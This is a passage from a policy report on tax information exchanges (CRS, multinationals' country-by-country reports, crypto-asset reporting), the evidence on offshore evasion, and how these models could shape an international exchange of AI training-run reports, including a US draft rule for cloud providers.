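Several researchers have used bank deposit statistics to study the CRS, as Johannesen and Zucman did for the 2009 crackdown. Deposits also respond to interest rates, exchange rates and economic growth, so a fall after 2016 would not by itself show that the CRS had worked. *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) dealt with this by comparing havens with other countries, a method known as difference-in-differences.

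Suppose French residents' deposits in Jersey fall from EUR 100 million to EUR 94.5 million after Jersey passes its CRS law, while their deposits in Sweden grow from EUR 100 million to EUR 105 million. Without the law, the Jersey deposits would presumably have grown by 5 percent too. The estimated effect is therefore a fall of 10 percent (94.5 / 105 = 0.9), rather than 5.5 percent.

Havens passed their laws at different times, so a single worldwide event is less likely to explain the result. Casi and colleagues also compared deposits that residents of the same country held in different places in the same quarter. A recession or tax amnesty in France, for example, would affect French residents' deposits in both Jersey and Sweden, so its effect would largely cancel out.

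One study found that the CRS reduced deposits in havens by 11.5 percent, or about $45 billion. The result depends heavily on which havens are included. In a working version of the study, deposits fell by 11.9 percent overall but by 27.9 percent when the EU's own havens were excluded, which an older EU directive on savings income already covered. The data end in September 2017, the month of the first exchanges, so they show how people reacted to the new laws rather than to tax authorities' use of the records.

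*Hidden Treasure* (Beer, Coelho and Leduc, 2019) used data from 1995 to 2018 and found that automatic exchange cut foreign-owned deposits in offshore centres by 25 percent on average, while exchange on request had no significant effect. *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS* (Boas, Collin and colleagues, 2025) reports that estimates of this reduction range from 12 to 35 percent, citing *Hidden Treasure* and other studies, including one by O'Reilly, Parra Ramírez and Stemmer.

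The effect runs in the same direction across the deposit studies, but deposits make up only about 18 percent of offshore wealth in Faye and colleagues' estimate. Deposit totals also cannot show whether an owner brought the money home and paid tax on it, bought gold or moved it to Miami.

### What Danish taxpayers did

In *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026) combined the CRS records that Denmark received with data on its residents' tax returns, wealth and international bank transfers.

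Researchers compared two kinds of transfer from tax havens to Denmark between 2005 and 2019. Some transfers came from accounts the recipients owned, and the CRS gave those people a reason to bring hidden money home. The rest came from other people's accounts, for example as wages or fees, which the CRS should not affect. The two kinds grew at a similar rate until 2012. Transfers from people's own accounts began to grow faster in 2013, when the G20 endorsed automatic exchange, and eventually rose by 150 percent relative to the others.

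Denmark's tax amnesty in 2012 and 2013 seems to explain little of this, because only 192 people used it and leaving them out hardly changed the result. The same comparison for countries that are not tax havens, where the CRS gave people little reason to move money, showed no such gap.

Most of this money seems to have been hidden. For every 100 kroner that arrived, the recipient's recorded wealth in Denmark rose by about 100 kroner. Declared foreign wealth did not fall, though it would have if the owner had already declared the money. Three years later, the recipient was paying 2.2 kroner more in tax each year. More than half of the increase in transfers came from the richest 0.1 percent of Danes.

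Other people left their money abroad but started to declare it. The number of taxpayers who declared foreign financial income rose from about 15,000 in 2015 to almost 50,000 in 2020. The researchers had no comparison group for this, so they assumed that the slow growth before 2016 would otherwise have continued. The timing supports them, because declarations jumped in 2016 among people with accounts in countries that first collected data for that year, and in 2017 among people with accounts in countries that started a year later.

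The study adds these responses up for accounts that people held in their own names:

| Wealth that would have stayed hidden without the exchange | DKK billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Owners brought it back to Denmark | 13.2 | 44% |
| Owners left it abroad but declared it | 6.0 | 20% |
| Undeclared, but visible in the banks' reports | 3.6 | 12% |
| Still hidden | 7.3 | 24% |
| Total | 30.1 | 100% |

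The study and many summaries of it put the decline in hidden wealth at 70 percent, which is a rounded figure. The decline is 67 percent if we count only wealth on which Denmark now collects tax. The total is the least certain number because the researchers had to estimate how much wealth people would have hidden without the exchange. A separate calculation from 2007 investment data gave a similar amount. There is less evidence for wealth held through companies, which makes up almost half of the household wealth in the reports. However, transfers from accounts that appear to belong to shell companies rose even more sharply.

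Faye and colleagues found no fall in worldwide offshore wealth, although one would be expected if people everywhere had brought money home as the Danes did. New money from fast-growing economies may have offset some of the expected decline, since the share owned by residents of middle- and low-income countries has risen by eight percentage points since 2001. The estimate also counts the United States as an offshore centre, so money that moved from Zurich to Miami stays in the total. People elsewhere may also have brought home less than the Danes did.

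The effect of the exchange also depends on how strongly a haven enforces the rules, because customers have little reason to move their money if their bank never reports. *Lost in Information* (Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues, 2023) compared countries' enforcement with records of bank transfers. Parrinello reports that strong enforcement in a haven increased repatriation by up to 73 percent, while weak enforcement had no detectable effect.

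### What the banks' reports leave out

The records that governments exchanged for 2022 covered almost EUR 12 trillion, and the EU Tax Observatory put offshore wealth that year at $11.5 trillion. These totals measure different things, although they are similar in size. The CRS figure includes ordinary accounts outside tax havens, such as those of people who once worked abroad, as well as the accounts of active businesses. It also counts many joint accounts more than once.

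Boas, Collin and colleagues asked 34 governments for more detailed figures and assembled data for 16 countries. Some governments refused, citing confidentiality, although the researchers had asked only for aggregate figures. Five countries supplied enough detail for a proper comparison. On average, the reports covered about 70 percent of those countries' estimated offshore wealth. The average would be 54 percent if joint accounts inflate the figures for Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom as much as they inflated Denmark's raw data. A newer version of the study, *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy*, gives a range of 38 to 93 percent for the countries with the best data.

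A shortfall can mean that banks fail to report, that the estimate of offshore wealth is too high, or that the money is in the United States. The Danish transfer records allow a more direct test. If someone sends money to or from their own foreign account in two consecutive years, the account must have been open at the end of the first year, and Denmark should have received a report on it.

In 2019 there were 20,383 such people, and the researchers could match only 48 percent of them to a report. Denmark matched 68 percent of all the reports it received on individuals' accounts, so an estimated (68 − 48) / 68, or about 30 percent, of the group had banks that sent nothing. This 30 percent probably had smaller accounts than average, since they held an estimated 17 percent of the group's foreign wealth. Some may have used legal loopholes, so the banks may not be at fault for every missing report.

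Peer reviewers could run the same test elsewhere, because it needs no cooperation from the foreign bank. It would still miss people who never transfer money between their foreign account and their home country.

### What tax offices do with the data

Belgium, Germany, Norway and Spain told Boas, Collin and colleagues that they could match between 82 and 96 percent of incoming records to a resident. Company accounts are harder to match. Germany matched only 39 percent of them, partly because companies have no international identification number. Companies hold 3 percent of the accounts in the 16-country data but 48 percent of the money.

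After matching a record to a taxpayer, a tax office must still decide whether the taxpayer did anything wrong. In Denmark, 3,655 people had declared at least DKK 5,000 less in foreign interest and dividends than their banks had reported. The tax authority completed 543 audits of people in this group, choosing the 100 largest cases and a random sample of the others.

From these audits, Boas, Johannesen and colleagues estimate that 78 percent of the 3,655 had under-declared, but that only about half of the apparently missing income was undeclared. The main cause of the false alarms was errors in the banks' reports, such as a wrong amount or currency, or a customer who did not live in Denmark. Among the 100 largest cases, more than half of the taxpayers had done nothing wrong. Denmark therefore cannot use these reports to correct tax returns automatically, as it can with data from Danish banks.

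In 2018 the Danish tax authority wrote to some taxpayers to say that it knew about their foreign accounts, which is cheaper than auditing them. In June, 8 percent of the recipients corrected their 2016 tax returns, compared with less than 1 percent of similar people who got no letter. The authority did not choose the recipients at random, so the letter may not explain the whole difference.

Other governments were slow to use the data or have published little about it. Norway made limited use of the data before 2022 because records arrived late and did not always identify the owner. Slovenia found that taxpayers had already declared only 19.7 percent of the accounts in its 2023 data, though they may not have been required to declare all of them. Britain estimated that 4 percent of the people it had matched to foreign accounts under-declared their foreign income in 2018–19, leaving about GBP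 0.3 billion in tax unpaid.

In South Africa, where the tax office checked few of the records, much foreign income remained undeclared after the exchange began. *Does automatic information exchange work in developing countries* (Johannesen, Riedel and Larsen, 2026) found that declared foreign financial income doubled from about $200 million to $400 million a year around the start of the exchange, but banks reported about $800 million. Taxpayers who did not declare such income were only about one percentage point more likely to face an audit correction than similar taxpayers who did, on top of a baseline of about 10 percent.

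If South Africa's bank reports contain as many errors as Denmark's, its taxpayers are more honest than one would infer from the $800 million. But the doubling is striking given how little the tax authority checked. It audited large account holders more, and they also responded most.

### The OECD's EUR 135 billion

The OECD says that governments have raised more than EUR 135 billion in tax, interest and penalties through voluntary disclosure programmes and "other offshore tax compliance initiatives" since countries committed to the CRS. The start date for this total and the measures it includes differ between OECD pages.

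The figure is the total amount collected, with no estimate of what governments would have collected without the exchange. People also came forward because of amnesties, leaks and the prosecution of Swiss banks, and some paid before countries exchanged the first CRS records. The approaching exchange probably prompted many disclosures, but the total does not show how many. Much of the money must also be back taxes and penalties, which a government can collect only once.

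The Danish estimate is much smaller and better supported. The repatriated wealth brings in about DKK 290 million (EUR 39 million) in additional tax each year, and Denmark has relatively little offshore wealth.

### Where the money moved instead

The best-documented destination outside the exchange is the United States, where Congress has still not closed the reporting gap. Casi and colleagues found that foreigners' deposits there were 10.9 percent higher than in other non-havens after the CRS took effect, an increase of about $55 billion in the published version. This is close to the $45 billion that left the havens, but the statistics record only balances and don't trace individual deposits. American interest rates were also rising at the time, which could have attracted honest savers.

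People can also avoid reporting by buying property, since the CRS covers only financial assets. Research by Bomare and Le Guern-Herry, which Parrinello summarises, suggests that about 9 percent of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016, some $45 billion, went into British real estate. That implies a total outflow of around $500 billion, over ten times the fall that Casi and colleagues measured. Casi and colleagues counted only deposits, included fewer owners and studied a different period, so the two results do not necessarily conflict, but neither gives a firm total.

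In December 2025 the OECD (2025) announced that 26 jurisdictions intended to exchange data on real estate automatically. The data will include owners, property values, past transactions and rental income, and the first exchanges should take place in 2029. In their joint statement, *Collective engagement to exchange readily available information on immovable property* (2025), the governments say they aim to join by 2029 or 2030.

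This agreement is weaker than the CRS. Countries will send what their authorities already have, on an "as is" basis, according to the OECD's *International tax compliance policies and best practices*. No bank or estate agent has to investigate who really owns a building, so a country with a poor land register will send poor data. If Morel bought a flat in London, the French authority could learn about it. It would not learn about a flat in Singapore, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates or the United States, none of which is on the list of participants in The Sovereign Group's *OECD To Extend Automatic Exchange Of Information On Overseas Real Estate* (2026).

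The CRS also leaves out precious metals and shares in unlisted companies, but there is little evidence on how much money moved into them. Casi and colleagues cite research on FATCA that found that Americans put more money into real estate and artwork. Crypto-assets were another gap, and the OECD has written separate rules for them.

Some owners can avoid a bank's report without moving their money. Bomare and Collin (2025), in *When Bankers Become Informants*, studied leaked data from a bank in the Isle of Man. According to Parrinello, the bank did not have to report 81 percent of the wealth that residents of CRS countries held there. That duty fell on funds, trust companies and wealth managers, some of which the clients themselves controlled, so those clients were in effect reporting on themselves. Parrinello proposes that banks report every account they maintain, which would put the duty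 on firms with more to lose from a scandal.

Other people acquired a new residence on paper. Parrinello cites a study by Langenmayr and Zyska, who found that after a country began selling citizenship, deposits in tax havens that nominally belonged to its residents rose by about 50 percent. Few buyers move to the country that sells them a passport, so many of these depositors probably still lived elsewhere. This works only if the bank accepts the new papers as proof of tax residence. The OECD's 2018 guidance and 2023 revision both make it harder to deceive the bank, but a customer who lies consistently can still succeed.

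### What to expect from AI developers

Developers who wanted to avoid a training-run exchange would have similar options, and some might act before it started if governments announced it years in advance. Danish taxpayers began moving money in 2013, three years before banks collected any CRS data.

A developer could rent chips in a country outside the exchange without moving its staff or headquarters, so one well-equipped country that doesn't take part could attract runs from many others. The developer's home country could still require it to report those runs, but would have no provider's record to check the report against.

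Developers could also train in their own data centres. This would resemble the Isle of Man case, since the company reporting the run would also have carried it out. Governments would have fewer independent records, but the shift would not prove that developers were avoiding the exchange, because many build data centres for commercial reasons.

Thresholds would give developers a third way to avoid reporting, since they could keep a run just below the threshold or split it between providers. The CRS offers little evidence on how common this would be, because it sets no minimum balance for reporting an individual's new account. Authorities could respond by lowering the threshold or counting related runs together.

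Governments would need independent data from before the announcement to detect any of this. The Danish study was possible because Danish banks had supplied transfer records since 2005, for reasons unrelated to the CRS. Records of chip sales and data-centre electricity use could serve the same purpose for AI. But there might be only a few dozen large training runs a year, too few for the statistical comparisons that work with thousands of bank customers. Officials would have to investigate individual cases, for example when a developer releases a model much more capable than its reported runs suggest.

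The rules for a training-run exchange would also need regular revision. The first exchanges under the revised CRS are due 13 years after the OECD adopted the original, and the first exchanges of property data 15 years after. A training-run exchange that took this long to close its gaps would be of little use, because developers can change how and where they train models within months. Its members could agree from the start to review the rules every year, and to let the participating authorities change the threshold and the list of reportable activities by vote, without a new treaty.

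## Two extensions: multinationals' country reports and crypto-asset reports

Governments have modeled two more exchanges on the CRS, one for the profits and taxes of large multinational companies and one for crypto-assets. Like the CRS, both use common file formats and encrypted transmission, but they differ from it in whom they cover, which country receives a firm's report, and what officials may do with the data.

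### A multinational's profits, country by country

A multinational can partly choose where its profits appear. If its French company pays its Irish company for the use of a brand, the payment lowers the French profit and raises the Irish one. Under tax law, the two should use the price that unrelated companies would have agreed on, called an arm's-length price. But French officials used to see little beyond the French company's books, so they could not easily tell whether the group was moving profit out of France.

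The OECD published rules to deal with this in October 2015 (EY, *OECD releases outcomes of eighth peer review on BEPS Action 13*), as part of a project on base erosion and profit shifting (BEPS), the practice of moving profits to places with low taxes. A group must file a country-by-country report if its combined revenue was at least EUR 750 million in the previous year. The OECD estimated at the time that this threshold would exempt 85 to 90 percent of multinational groups but cover about 90 percent of corporate revenue. The exchange therefore concerns a few thousand groups, while the CRS covers 171 million accounts.

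For each country where it operates, the group reports its revenue, its profit before tax, the income tax it paid and the tax it accrued for the year. It also reports its stated capital, accumulated earnings, tangible assets and number of employees, according to the OECD's *Progress continues in strengthening tax transparency through country-by-country reporting* (2025). Part of the report of an invented Canadian group, Northfield Tools, might look like this:

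| Country | Revenue (EUR million) | Profit before tax (EUR million) | Tax accrued (EUR million) | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 500 | 40 | 10 | 2,000 |
| France | 300 | 6 | 1.5 | 1,200 |
| Ireland | 200 | 90 | 13.5 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 136 | 25 | 3,230 |

Northfield earns EUR 3 million of profit per employee in Ireland and EUR 5,000 in France. A French official would want to know why. The Irish company may own valuable patents that it developed itself, or the French company may be paying it too much. The official can't tell which from the report alone, but might never have asked about the difference without it.

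### One filing, with a fallback

Northfield's parent company files the report with the Canadian tax authority within 12 months of the end of its financial year. Canada then normally has three more months to send it to every partner country where the group has a company or a permanent place of business. France and Ireland both receive the whole report, including each other's figures. Under the CRS, by contrast, a country receives only the records of its own residents.

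France may demand the report from Northfield's French company only if the normal route fails. This can happen if Canada does not require the report, has no exchange agreement in effect with France, or persistently fails to send what it has agreed to send. The fallback is called *local filing*.

Tax Research UK's *The OECD fails to deliver country-by-country reporting for developing countries* (2015) criticised the route through the parent's country, because that country shares reports only with states that have an information exchange agreement with it. The blog acknowledged that the fallback gave some protection. The Tax Justice Network (2017), a campaign group, also objected that a country has to pass its own reporting law before it can receive reports, even if no group above the threshold has its headquarters there. A developing country could instead certify that it had no such groups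 and so avoid failing its peer review, but it would not receive the reports.

The condition exists because a multinational could otherwise move its headquarters to a country without a reporting law. But it means that a poor country that hosts only subsidiaries has to pass a reporting law for locally headquartered multinationals, even though it has none, before it can see the figures of the groups that operate there.

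By April 2025 more than 120 jurisdictions had reporting laws, which covered almost all groups above the threshold. The OECD counted over 4,900 exchange relationships between pairs of countries.

### Why the United States takes part in this one

The United States has not joined the CRS, but it does exchange country-by-country reports. It has not signed the multilateral agreement for them, so it negotiates with each partner separately. It signed the first such agreement with the Netherlands in April 2017 (Nevius, 2017, *US signs first agreement to exchange tax information*) and has since signed dozens more. American groups report if their revenue is at least $850 million, which was close to the OECD's threshold of EUR 750 million when the OECD set it.

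The fallback helps to explain the difference. Without an agreement, the Netherlands and every other country with a reporting law could have demanded the report from an American group's local company. Under an agreement, the group files a single form with the IRS, which passes it on. The exchange therefore spared American multinationals dozens of separate filings, whereas the CRS would give American banks no similar benefit. The US Treasury could also require the reports by regulation, without a new law from Congress.

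### What officials may do with a report

The agreement between the tax authorities limits the use of country-by-country reports more tightly than the CRS limits the use of bank data. Officials may use the reports to assess whether a group is likely to be shifting profits, for economic and statistical analysis, and as a starting point for questions in an audit. They may not raise a company's taxable profit based on the report alone.

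In Northfield's case, French officials might be tempted to divide the group's profit by headcount. France has 1,200 of the 3,230 employees, so its share would be:

136 × 1,200 / 3,230 = about EUR 50 million

The French company declared EUR 6 million. If France taxed it on EUR 50 million because of this calculation, Northfield could ask the authorities of the countries involved to resolve the dispute, and France would have to give up the increase. To tax more than EUR 6 million, French officials must examine the actual payments between the companies and show that the prices were wrong.

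This rule addressed companies' serious worry that governments would use the reports to replace arm's-length prices with a formula. They also worried about leaks. International Tax Review's *OECD questions country-by-country reporting implementation after confidentiality concerns* describes how they raised confidentiality at a public consultation in Paris. A competitor who saw Northfield's report would learn that Northfield makes a 2 percent margin in France and 45 percent in Ireland, and could guess where it has room to cut prices. Removing the company's name would hardly help, because anyone in the tool business would recognise a Canadian group with 1,200 employees in France.

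Every year, the OECD reviews how countries handle the reports. Its ninth review, *Country-by-Country Reporting* (2026), appeared in October and covers 142 jurisdictions. It assesses their laws, their arrangements for exchanging reports, and whether they keep the reports confidential and use them appropriately. Dancau's *OECD Reports Record Progress in Global Country-by-Country Reporting Compliance for 2025* describes the previous year's review, in which 107 jurisdictions had gone through the Global Forum's confidentiality assessment without receiving a plan of things to fix, up from 99 in 2024. Reviewers found sufficient measures to ensure appropriate use in 89 jurisdictions, up from 84.

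That left 53 of the 142 without a finding that their measures were sufficient, though many of these probably receive no reports. The finding concerns a country's rules and procedures, such as instructions to auditors, and doesn't show how officials behave. There seems to be no public case of a tax authority breaking the limits on use. This is mildly encouraging after eight years of exchange, but disputes between tax authorities are confidential, so an authority could have misused a report and conceded the dispute without the public learning of it.

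An EU directive has since changed the argument about secrecy by making large multinationals publish some of the same figures. They must give separate figures for each EU member state and for countries on the EU's blacklist, but may combine the rest. They can also delay publishing information that would seriously harm their commercial position. The Fair Tax Foundation's *Public Country-by-Country Reporting (pCbCR)*, which tracks the filings, finds that most affected companies have implemented the rules "with integrity and courage", and that some publish figures for every country where they operate. Those companies evidently decided that they could accept competitors seeing the numbers. Others may have more to lose, and a company can publish old profit figures more comfortably than plans for a new product.

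### Crypto firms without an office

The Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF) covers an industry that hardly existed when FATCA set the pattern for the CRS. A crypto exchange can serve customers in a hundred countries through a website. It may not count as a financial institution under the CRS, and customers can also hold crypto-assets in their own digital wallets without using a firm. In April 2021 the G20 asked the OECD to design a separate system for exchanging information on crypto-assets, according to *Jersey's Signature of the New Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement* (States of Jersey, 2025), a report by the island's government. The OECD adopted the rules in June 2023.

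The rules apply to anyone who exchanges crypto-assets for customers as a business, either for ordinary money or for other crypto-assets. This includes brokers, operators of crypto cash machines and some "decentralised" exchanges, which run largely on software. The definition depends on what a firm does, so a company can't avoid the rules by calling itself a technology platform.

Each firm then has to know which country's authority to report to. The OECD lists four kinds of link between a firm and a country, in order of priority. Suppose an invented exchange, Tidewater, has a link of each kind:

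| Priority | Link | Tidewater's country |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The firm is resident there for tax | Ireland |
| 2 | It is incorporated there, and is a legal person there or has to file tax returns | Jersey |
| 3 | Its managers run it from there | Germany |
| 4 | It has a regular place of business there | Japan |

If all four countries take part, Tidewater reports only in Ireland, which sends the data to the customers' home countries. If Ireland does not take part, Tidewater reports in the first country that does, in the order Jersey, Germany, Japan. A lower-ranked country releases Tidewater from its duty only if Tidewater completes the work in a higher-ranked partner country, so neglecting its Irish obligations would not free it from those in the other three.

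If two countries have equally strong claims, for instance because both treat Tidewater as tax resident, it can report in one and notify the other that it has done so. Branches are an exception to the order. If Tidewater carries out some transactions through a branch in Spain, the branch reports them there, and Tidewater does not have to report them again in the other countries.

None of the tests depends on where the customers live. A firm with links only to countries outside the exchange could have a million French customers and report none of them under the OECD's rules. The EU's version of the rules also requires foreign crypto firms with customers in the EU to register and report in a member state. Enforcing that against a firm with no staff or assets in Europe will be difficult.

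### What a crypto firm reports

Claire Morel, the French taxpayer from the earlier examples, opens an account at Tidewater in January. She buys 2 bitcoin for EUR 100,000. When the price has risen to EUR 60,000 per bitcoin, she exchanges one of them for 20 units of ether, another crypto-asset, and sends half a bitcoin to a wallet that she controls herself. Tidewater's report gives her identity and tax residence, as a bank's would, and these totals for the year:

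| | Bitcoin | Ether |
|---|---|---|
| Bought with ordinary money | 2 units, EUR 100,000 | None |
| Given in exchange for other crypto-assets | 1 unit, EUR 60,000 | None |
| Received in exchange for other crypto-assets | None | 20 units, EUR 60,000 |
| Sent to a wallet not known to belong to a firm | 0.5 units, EUR 30,000 | None |

The report also gives the number of transactions of each kind. It treats an exchange of bitcoin for ether as a sale and a purchase, each at market value, because some countries tax such an exchange like a sale for cash.

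A CRS report gives an account's balance and income, while a CARF report gives transactions and no balance. The French authority would therefore have to work out that Morel still holds half a bitcoin at Tidewater. It would learn that she moved EUR 30,000 to a private wallet, but would have to request the wallet's address. If she later spent that half bitcoin without using a reporting firm, CARF would not cover the payment.

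The crypto-asset rules are stricter about existing customers than the CRS, which lets banks rely on their own records for many old accounts. Crypto firms must obtain a signed statement of tax residence from every existing customer within 12 months of the rules taking effect. In Jersey, firms must stop carrying out transactions for existing customers who have not given their details by 31 December 2026. Customers who want to keep trading therefore have a reason to answer, though they can still answer falsely.

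### A separate agreement and a slow start

CARF has its own multilateral agreement between tax authorities, because the CRS agreement covers only the data that the CRS describes. The new agreement is based on the same article of the tax convention and works the same way. Jersey and 47 other jurisdictions signed it in November 2024. Jersey still had to plan separate agreements with the United Kingdom, Guernsey and the Isle of Man, because the four cannot use the convention to exchange data with one another.

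The Global Forum put pressure on the places where crypto firms were likely to settle. In 2024 it named Jersey a jurisdiction of "immediate relevance" and required it to commit to the reporting rules, although the States of Jersey expected them to apply to no more than twenty businesses. A jurisdiction with few firms can still become a refuge, since one exchange can serve millions of customers.

By November 2023, 48 countries and jurisdictions had announced that they intended to implement the framework by 2027, according to the OECD's *Secretary-General Mathias Cormann welcomes pledge by 48 countries* (2023). By December 2025, 75 jurisdictions had committed to it, including "the vast majority" of crypto-asset centres, the OECD said in Bloomberg Government's *Crypto Reporting Rules Committed to by 75 Countries, OECD Says* (2025). RegFollower reported in March 2026 that the number had reached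 76, with first exchanges planned for 2027, 2028 or 2029.

Some starting dates have slipped. In June 2025, the OECD's *Jurisdictions committed to implement the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework* (2025) listed 52 jurisdictions that were to exchange data by 2027. When data collection began in January 2026, Vixio's *Crypto Firms in 48 Jurisdictions Face New Tax Reporting Rules* (2026) put the number at 48. Switzerland was among the 52, but its government now plans to share data from 2028. Faridi's *Swiss Federal Council Names 57 Partner Jurisdictions For Crypto Tax Reporting* (2026) reports that the government approved 57 partners on 25 November 2026, including the United Kingdom and every EU member state. Switzerland will send data only to partners that express an interest and meet the OECD's standards.

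In Jersey, firms must file their first reports by 30 June 2027. The first worldwide deadline for exchanging data is three months later, so it is too early to tell whether the reports will be accurate or useful.

### From mandate to first exchange

All three exchanges took years to build:

| Exchange | G20 backing | Rules published or adopted | Data collection began | First exchanges | Total time |
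|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRS | September 2013 | July 2014 | January 2016 | September 2017 | 4 years |
| Country-by-country reports | September 2013 | October 2015 | January 2016 | June 2018 | 4 years 9 months |
| CARF | April 2021 | June 2023 | January 2026 | September 2027 (due) | 6 years 5 months |

CARF took longer than the CRS, even though its designers could copy much from earlier standards. The OECD spent 26 months on CARF's rules, and countries then had two and a half years to pass laws before data collection began. For the CRS, the rules took ten months and countries had a year and a half. The CRS built on FATCA and had strong political support after the Swiss banking scandals. CARF's designers had to define a new industry, and many legislatures were working on the revised CRS at the same time.

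In both exchanges, a year of data collection and the nine months allowed for sending the data add another 21 months.

If the G20 asked for an exchange of training-run reports in December 2027, at the end of Britain's presidency, countries would exchange the first reports in December 2031 at the pace of the CRS, or in May 2034 at the pace of CARF. Governments could cut most of the last 21 months by having providers report each run soon after it ends instead of at the end of the year. They could also start with the handful of countries that have most of the chips. Writing the rules and passing the laws would be harder to speed up, and AI has no equivalent of FATCA that has already made companies in dozens of countries build reporting systems.

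### Few records and strict limits on use

With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, a training-run exchange would look more like country-by-country reporting than like the CRS. It might contain a few dozen records a year, and specialists could identify the company behind each one from the figures alone. If a report listed a run that used 30,000 chips in Malaysia for 100 days, competitors would probably know which developer was responsible. Governments could not protect developers by removing names. Publishing only national totals usually wouldn't protect them either, because one country's total might consist of a single run.

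The agreement would therefore have to rely more on limits on how officials use the reports. Under a rule modelled on the one for country-by-country reports, officials could use a report to decide whom to question, or to check whether a developer had disclosed a run, but could not penalise a developer on the basis of the report alone. A provider's bill shows only an upper limit on the size of a run, and profit per employee is only a sign of possible profit shifting, so in both cases officials need more evidence before they act. The agreement could also forbid officials from passing reports to domestic AI companies or to the ministries that support them.

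Such a ban would be harder to enforce than the tax rule. A tax authority that misuses a report usually ends up sending the company a tax bill, which the company can see and contest. If an official told a national AI company how much computing power a foreign rival was using, the rival would probably never find out. The participating authorities would need to log who opened each report and let outsiders inspect the logs.

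They should also send each report to as few countries as possible, because each copy adds to the risk of a breach. If a developer had offices in 39 foreign countries, the country-by-country method would send its full report to 39 foreign tax offices. The CRS method of sending a record only to the customer's home country would be safer.

### Assigning each cloud provider to one country

Large cloud providers, like crypto firms, operate across several countries. An American provider might sign its European contracts through an Irish company and house its chips in Malaysia, so three countries could plausibly claim its reports. Tests applied in a fixed order, like CARF's, would assign the provider to one of them so that it wouldn't have to report the same run three times.

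The tests would need some changes because CARF treats each company in a group as a separate firm. The Irish and Malaysian companies might report separately from their American parent, and a run spread across their data centres could look like several smaller ones. Country-by-country reporting avoids this by making the parent file for the whole group. A training-run exchange could adopt that rule and use the ordered tests to decide where the group reports. It should probably leave out CARF's exception for branches, which would split the total again. Malaysia could still receive a copy of any report about chips on its territory, since its officials are the ones who can inspect the data centres there.

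Putting the parent's country first would give the United States most of the reports, and the United States might not join. If it didn't, fallbacks like those in both tax exchanges would let Ireland or Malaysia demand the report from the provider's local company. That company might not have the group's records, and American law might restrict what the parent could hand over. But a provider that faced separate demands from every country where it operates would have a reason to want the United States in the exchange, as American multinationals did with country-by-country reports.

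The fallback would not work against a provider with its headquarters, staff and chips all in countries outside the exchange. Participating countries could copy the EU's crypto rule and require such a provider to register if it rents chips to their developers. If it refused, they could forbid their developers to use it. That would give a Canadian developer a reason to choose a provider that reports, but it would not affect developers based outside the exchange.

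## Training-run reports that the United States and the European Union have drafted or required

Countries can exchange training-run reports only if domestic law requires someone to file them. Harbour Bank's record on Claire Morel existed because Singaporean law required it. The US Commerce Department drafted a similar duty for cloud providers in January 2024 but seems never to have brought it into force. The European Union has a reporting duty in force, but it applies to the model's developer, not to the company that rents out the chips.

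### The American draft for cloud providers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, drafted *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The draft would require American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of every foreign customer and to report those who train certain large AI models.

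The duties would apply to any American company that rents out processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. They would cover American resellers and the foreign branches of American companies, but not foreign subsidiaries.

If the Canadian developer renting chips in Malaysia signs its contract with the American parent company, the parent has to report it, even though the chips are abroad. If the developer signs with a Malaysian subsidiary that owns its own chips, nobody has to report. If the subsidiary resells the parent's capacity, it probably counts as a "foreign reseller", for which the draft has separate rules.

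Under the cloud draft, a foreign reseller would have to check its customers' identities and report training runs to its American supplier, which would pass the reports to Commerce. The supplier would have to cut off resellers that refused. FATCA put similar pressure on foreign banks, but the United States supported it by signing agreements with their governments, and it had no such agreements for the cloud draft.

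American developers would not appear in these reports unless they were training a model for someone abroad. This would suit an exchange, since banks under the CRS also report only customers who live in another country. Commerce would hold reports on Canadian, French and Japanese developers, and their home governments would be the obvious recipients.

The identity checks also resemble the CRS. For a corporate customer, the provider would have to identify anyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company or exercises substantial control over it. BIS decided against requiring national identification numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome. Tax authorities would struggle to match reports without such numbers, but officials could match a few dozen AI developers by name.

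### A trigger without a number

A provider would have to report a transaction if it knew that the transaction could result in a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks, for example by finding software vulnerabilities. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid reporting by deliberately not asking.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces the text of the draft, which gives examples of what must be reported. In one, an American company invests in a foreign start-up and pays partly in cloud credits. The company must report the deal if it has reason to believe that the start-up will use the credits to train such a model. In another, a training run is at first too modest to report, but it becomes reportable when changes give the provider reason to believe that the model will qualify.

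None of this specifies how large a run has to be before a provider must report it. BIS planned to set the technical conditions in later rules, which it could update as the technology changed. BSA, a software industry group, asked BIS to limit the reports to customers who use a very large, defined amount of compute, and suggested 10²⁶ FLOP.

This was the industry's best objection, because a provider can count chip-hours but can hardly judge whether an unfinished model will be good at hacking. BIS also had good reason to keep the numerical threshold out of the main rule, since a fixed threshold goes out of date. It could have met both concerns by publishing an initial threshold alongside the draft.

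### What the report would contain

The provider would have to give the following information about the customer:

- its name and ultimate owner
- its address, the country whose law it is organised under, and the place the training request came from
- how it pays, including card or account numbers
- its email address and telephone number
- the IP addresses (internet addresses) it used to reach the account, with the date and time of each access

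It would also have to describe the training run:

- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and end dates
- training practices, including the type of AI chip
- how the model's weights are stored and protected
- any incidents in the past four years in which somebody gained unauthorised access to model weights or source code

A provider could take most of the customer details from its own records, but it would often have to ask the customer for the last two items, so part of the report would be the developer's own account.

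The list leaves out the number of chips and the location of the data centre. The provider knows both, and officials in Malaysia would need them to inspect the site. BIS could ask for more information, but only about activities or risks that concern American national security.

A provider would have 15 days from the transaction, or from learning of it, to report it to Commerce. It would also have 15 days to answer follow-up questions, and 15 days from discovering a mistake to correct it. If the Canadian developer signed its contract on 1 March 2027, Commerce would have the report by 16 March, possibly before the run began. Under the CRS timetable, Canada would receive a record of the same run by 30 September 2028.

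An early report like this is a forecast, and the draft does not require a final report with the actual figures. If the developer stops the training run halfway, the estimate may stay on file.

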